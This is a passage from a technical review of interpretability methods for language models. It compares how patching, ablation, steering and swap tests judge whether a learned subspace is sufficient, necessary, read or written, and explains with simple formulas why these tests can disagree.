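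- *Transfer*: take the difference between two concepts under one set of examples, rotate it to fit the subspace for another set, and add it to the hidden state there.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the subspace is central to how the model makes its predictions, and that attention heads in early and middle layers build it from the examples.

Isolation is a stricter test than an interchange intervention, which leaves the rest of the base state in place. But later heads can still read the examples at other token positions, so even a good isolation result doesn't mean the subspace contains everything the model needs. Ablation and isolation also replace what they remove with zero rather than the average, which may inflate the damage. Transfer is the strictest of the four tests, because the rotation is fitted on other concepts and the inserted difference comes from other examples. Random subspaces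 are a weak control for the ablation, as they were for concept scrubbing.

### The verdicts side by side

The table adds four cases from earlier experiments. A dash marks a criterion for which there is no comparable result.

| Subspace | Sufficient | Necessary | Read | Written | Faithful on natural inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-space, Gurnee and colleagues | Up to 70% of swaps on questions with a hidden step | For those questions; not for multiple choice | Strongly, but the search favours this | Yes; some heads copy it between positions | Readouts track reported words; naturalness of edited states unclear |
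| Language axis, Srivastav | Steering works, mostly beyond the natural difference | Clearly only at the last layer | Only inferred from steering | Yes, by construction | – |
| Conceptual subspace, Xu and colleagues | Judged causal from patching, isolation and transfer | Judged central from ablation | Inferred from interventions | Yes, by attention heads | Structure is stable across sets of examples |
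| Name position in GPT-2's residual stream, Makelov and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes, by known heads | Yes, by known heads | Values separate the two name orders |
| Name position in GPT-2's MLP, Makelov and colleagues | Partly | – | Only part of the direction | Hardly, in the part that is read | Patch produces an unusual output |
| Induction subspace, Wang | – | Yes, but removal can disable the whole model | Favoured by the search | Favoured by the search | – |
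| Arithmetic "truth", *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* | Yes | – | – | – | Tracks the model's answer, not the truth |

A subspace's success on a criterion should count for less if the search that found the subspace selected for that criterion. Steering is therefore more informative about the language axis than variation along it, and evidence about writing to the J-space is more informative than evidence about reading from it.

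### Why the tests disagree

Most of the disagreements follow from what each test multiplies together. Let $d$ be a direction of length 1, $w$ the gradient of the output being measured, $\Delta$ the difference between the hidden states on two inputs, and $a$ the baseline for ablation. For small edits:

| Test | What determines the result |
|---|---|
| Decoding | $d \cdot \Delta$, relative to other variation along $d$ |
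| Steering by a distance $s$ | $s\,(w \cdot d)$ |
| Swap between inputs | $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$ |
| Ablation | $-(w \cdot d)\big(d \cdot (h - a)\big)$ |

*Decodable but not read* means that $d \cdot \Delta$ is large and $w \cdot d$ is close to zero. Because $w$ belongs to a particular output, the same direction can be read for one task but not for another. For example, the J-lens vector for "Spanish" affects the answer when the model has to name the language but hardly affects which Spanish word comes next, although a probe would give the same result in both cases.

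*Effective but not written* is the reverse, with a large $w \cdot d$ and a $d \cdot \Delta$ near zero. Steering works because its effect doesn't depend on $\Delta$, but swapping the model's own values has almost no effect. Gurnee and colleagues made Claude report a thought about lightning by adding the J-lens vector for "lightning" while it read an unrelated prompt. This shows that the model can read the direction, but not that it writes to it, since the experimenters added the vector themselves. LoReFT edits can also set values that the model doesn't produce on its own. A mixed direction like the one in GPT-2's MLP can pass even the swap test.

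A subspace may test as *used but not necessary* for several reasons. The baseline $a$ may be so close to the natural value that the ablation has little effect, as may have happened with the language axis. The model may hold a second copy of the information outside $d$, which the formula for a single direction leaves out. Later layers may also rebuild what the ablation removed. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with the remainder is direct evidence of this, since its success rate fell from 28% to 6% when they prevented the J-space coordinates from changing.
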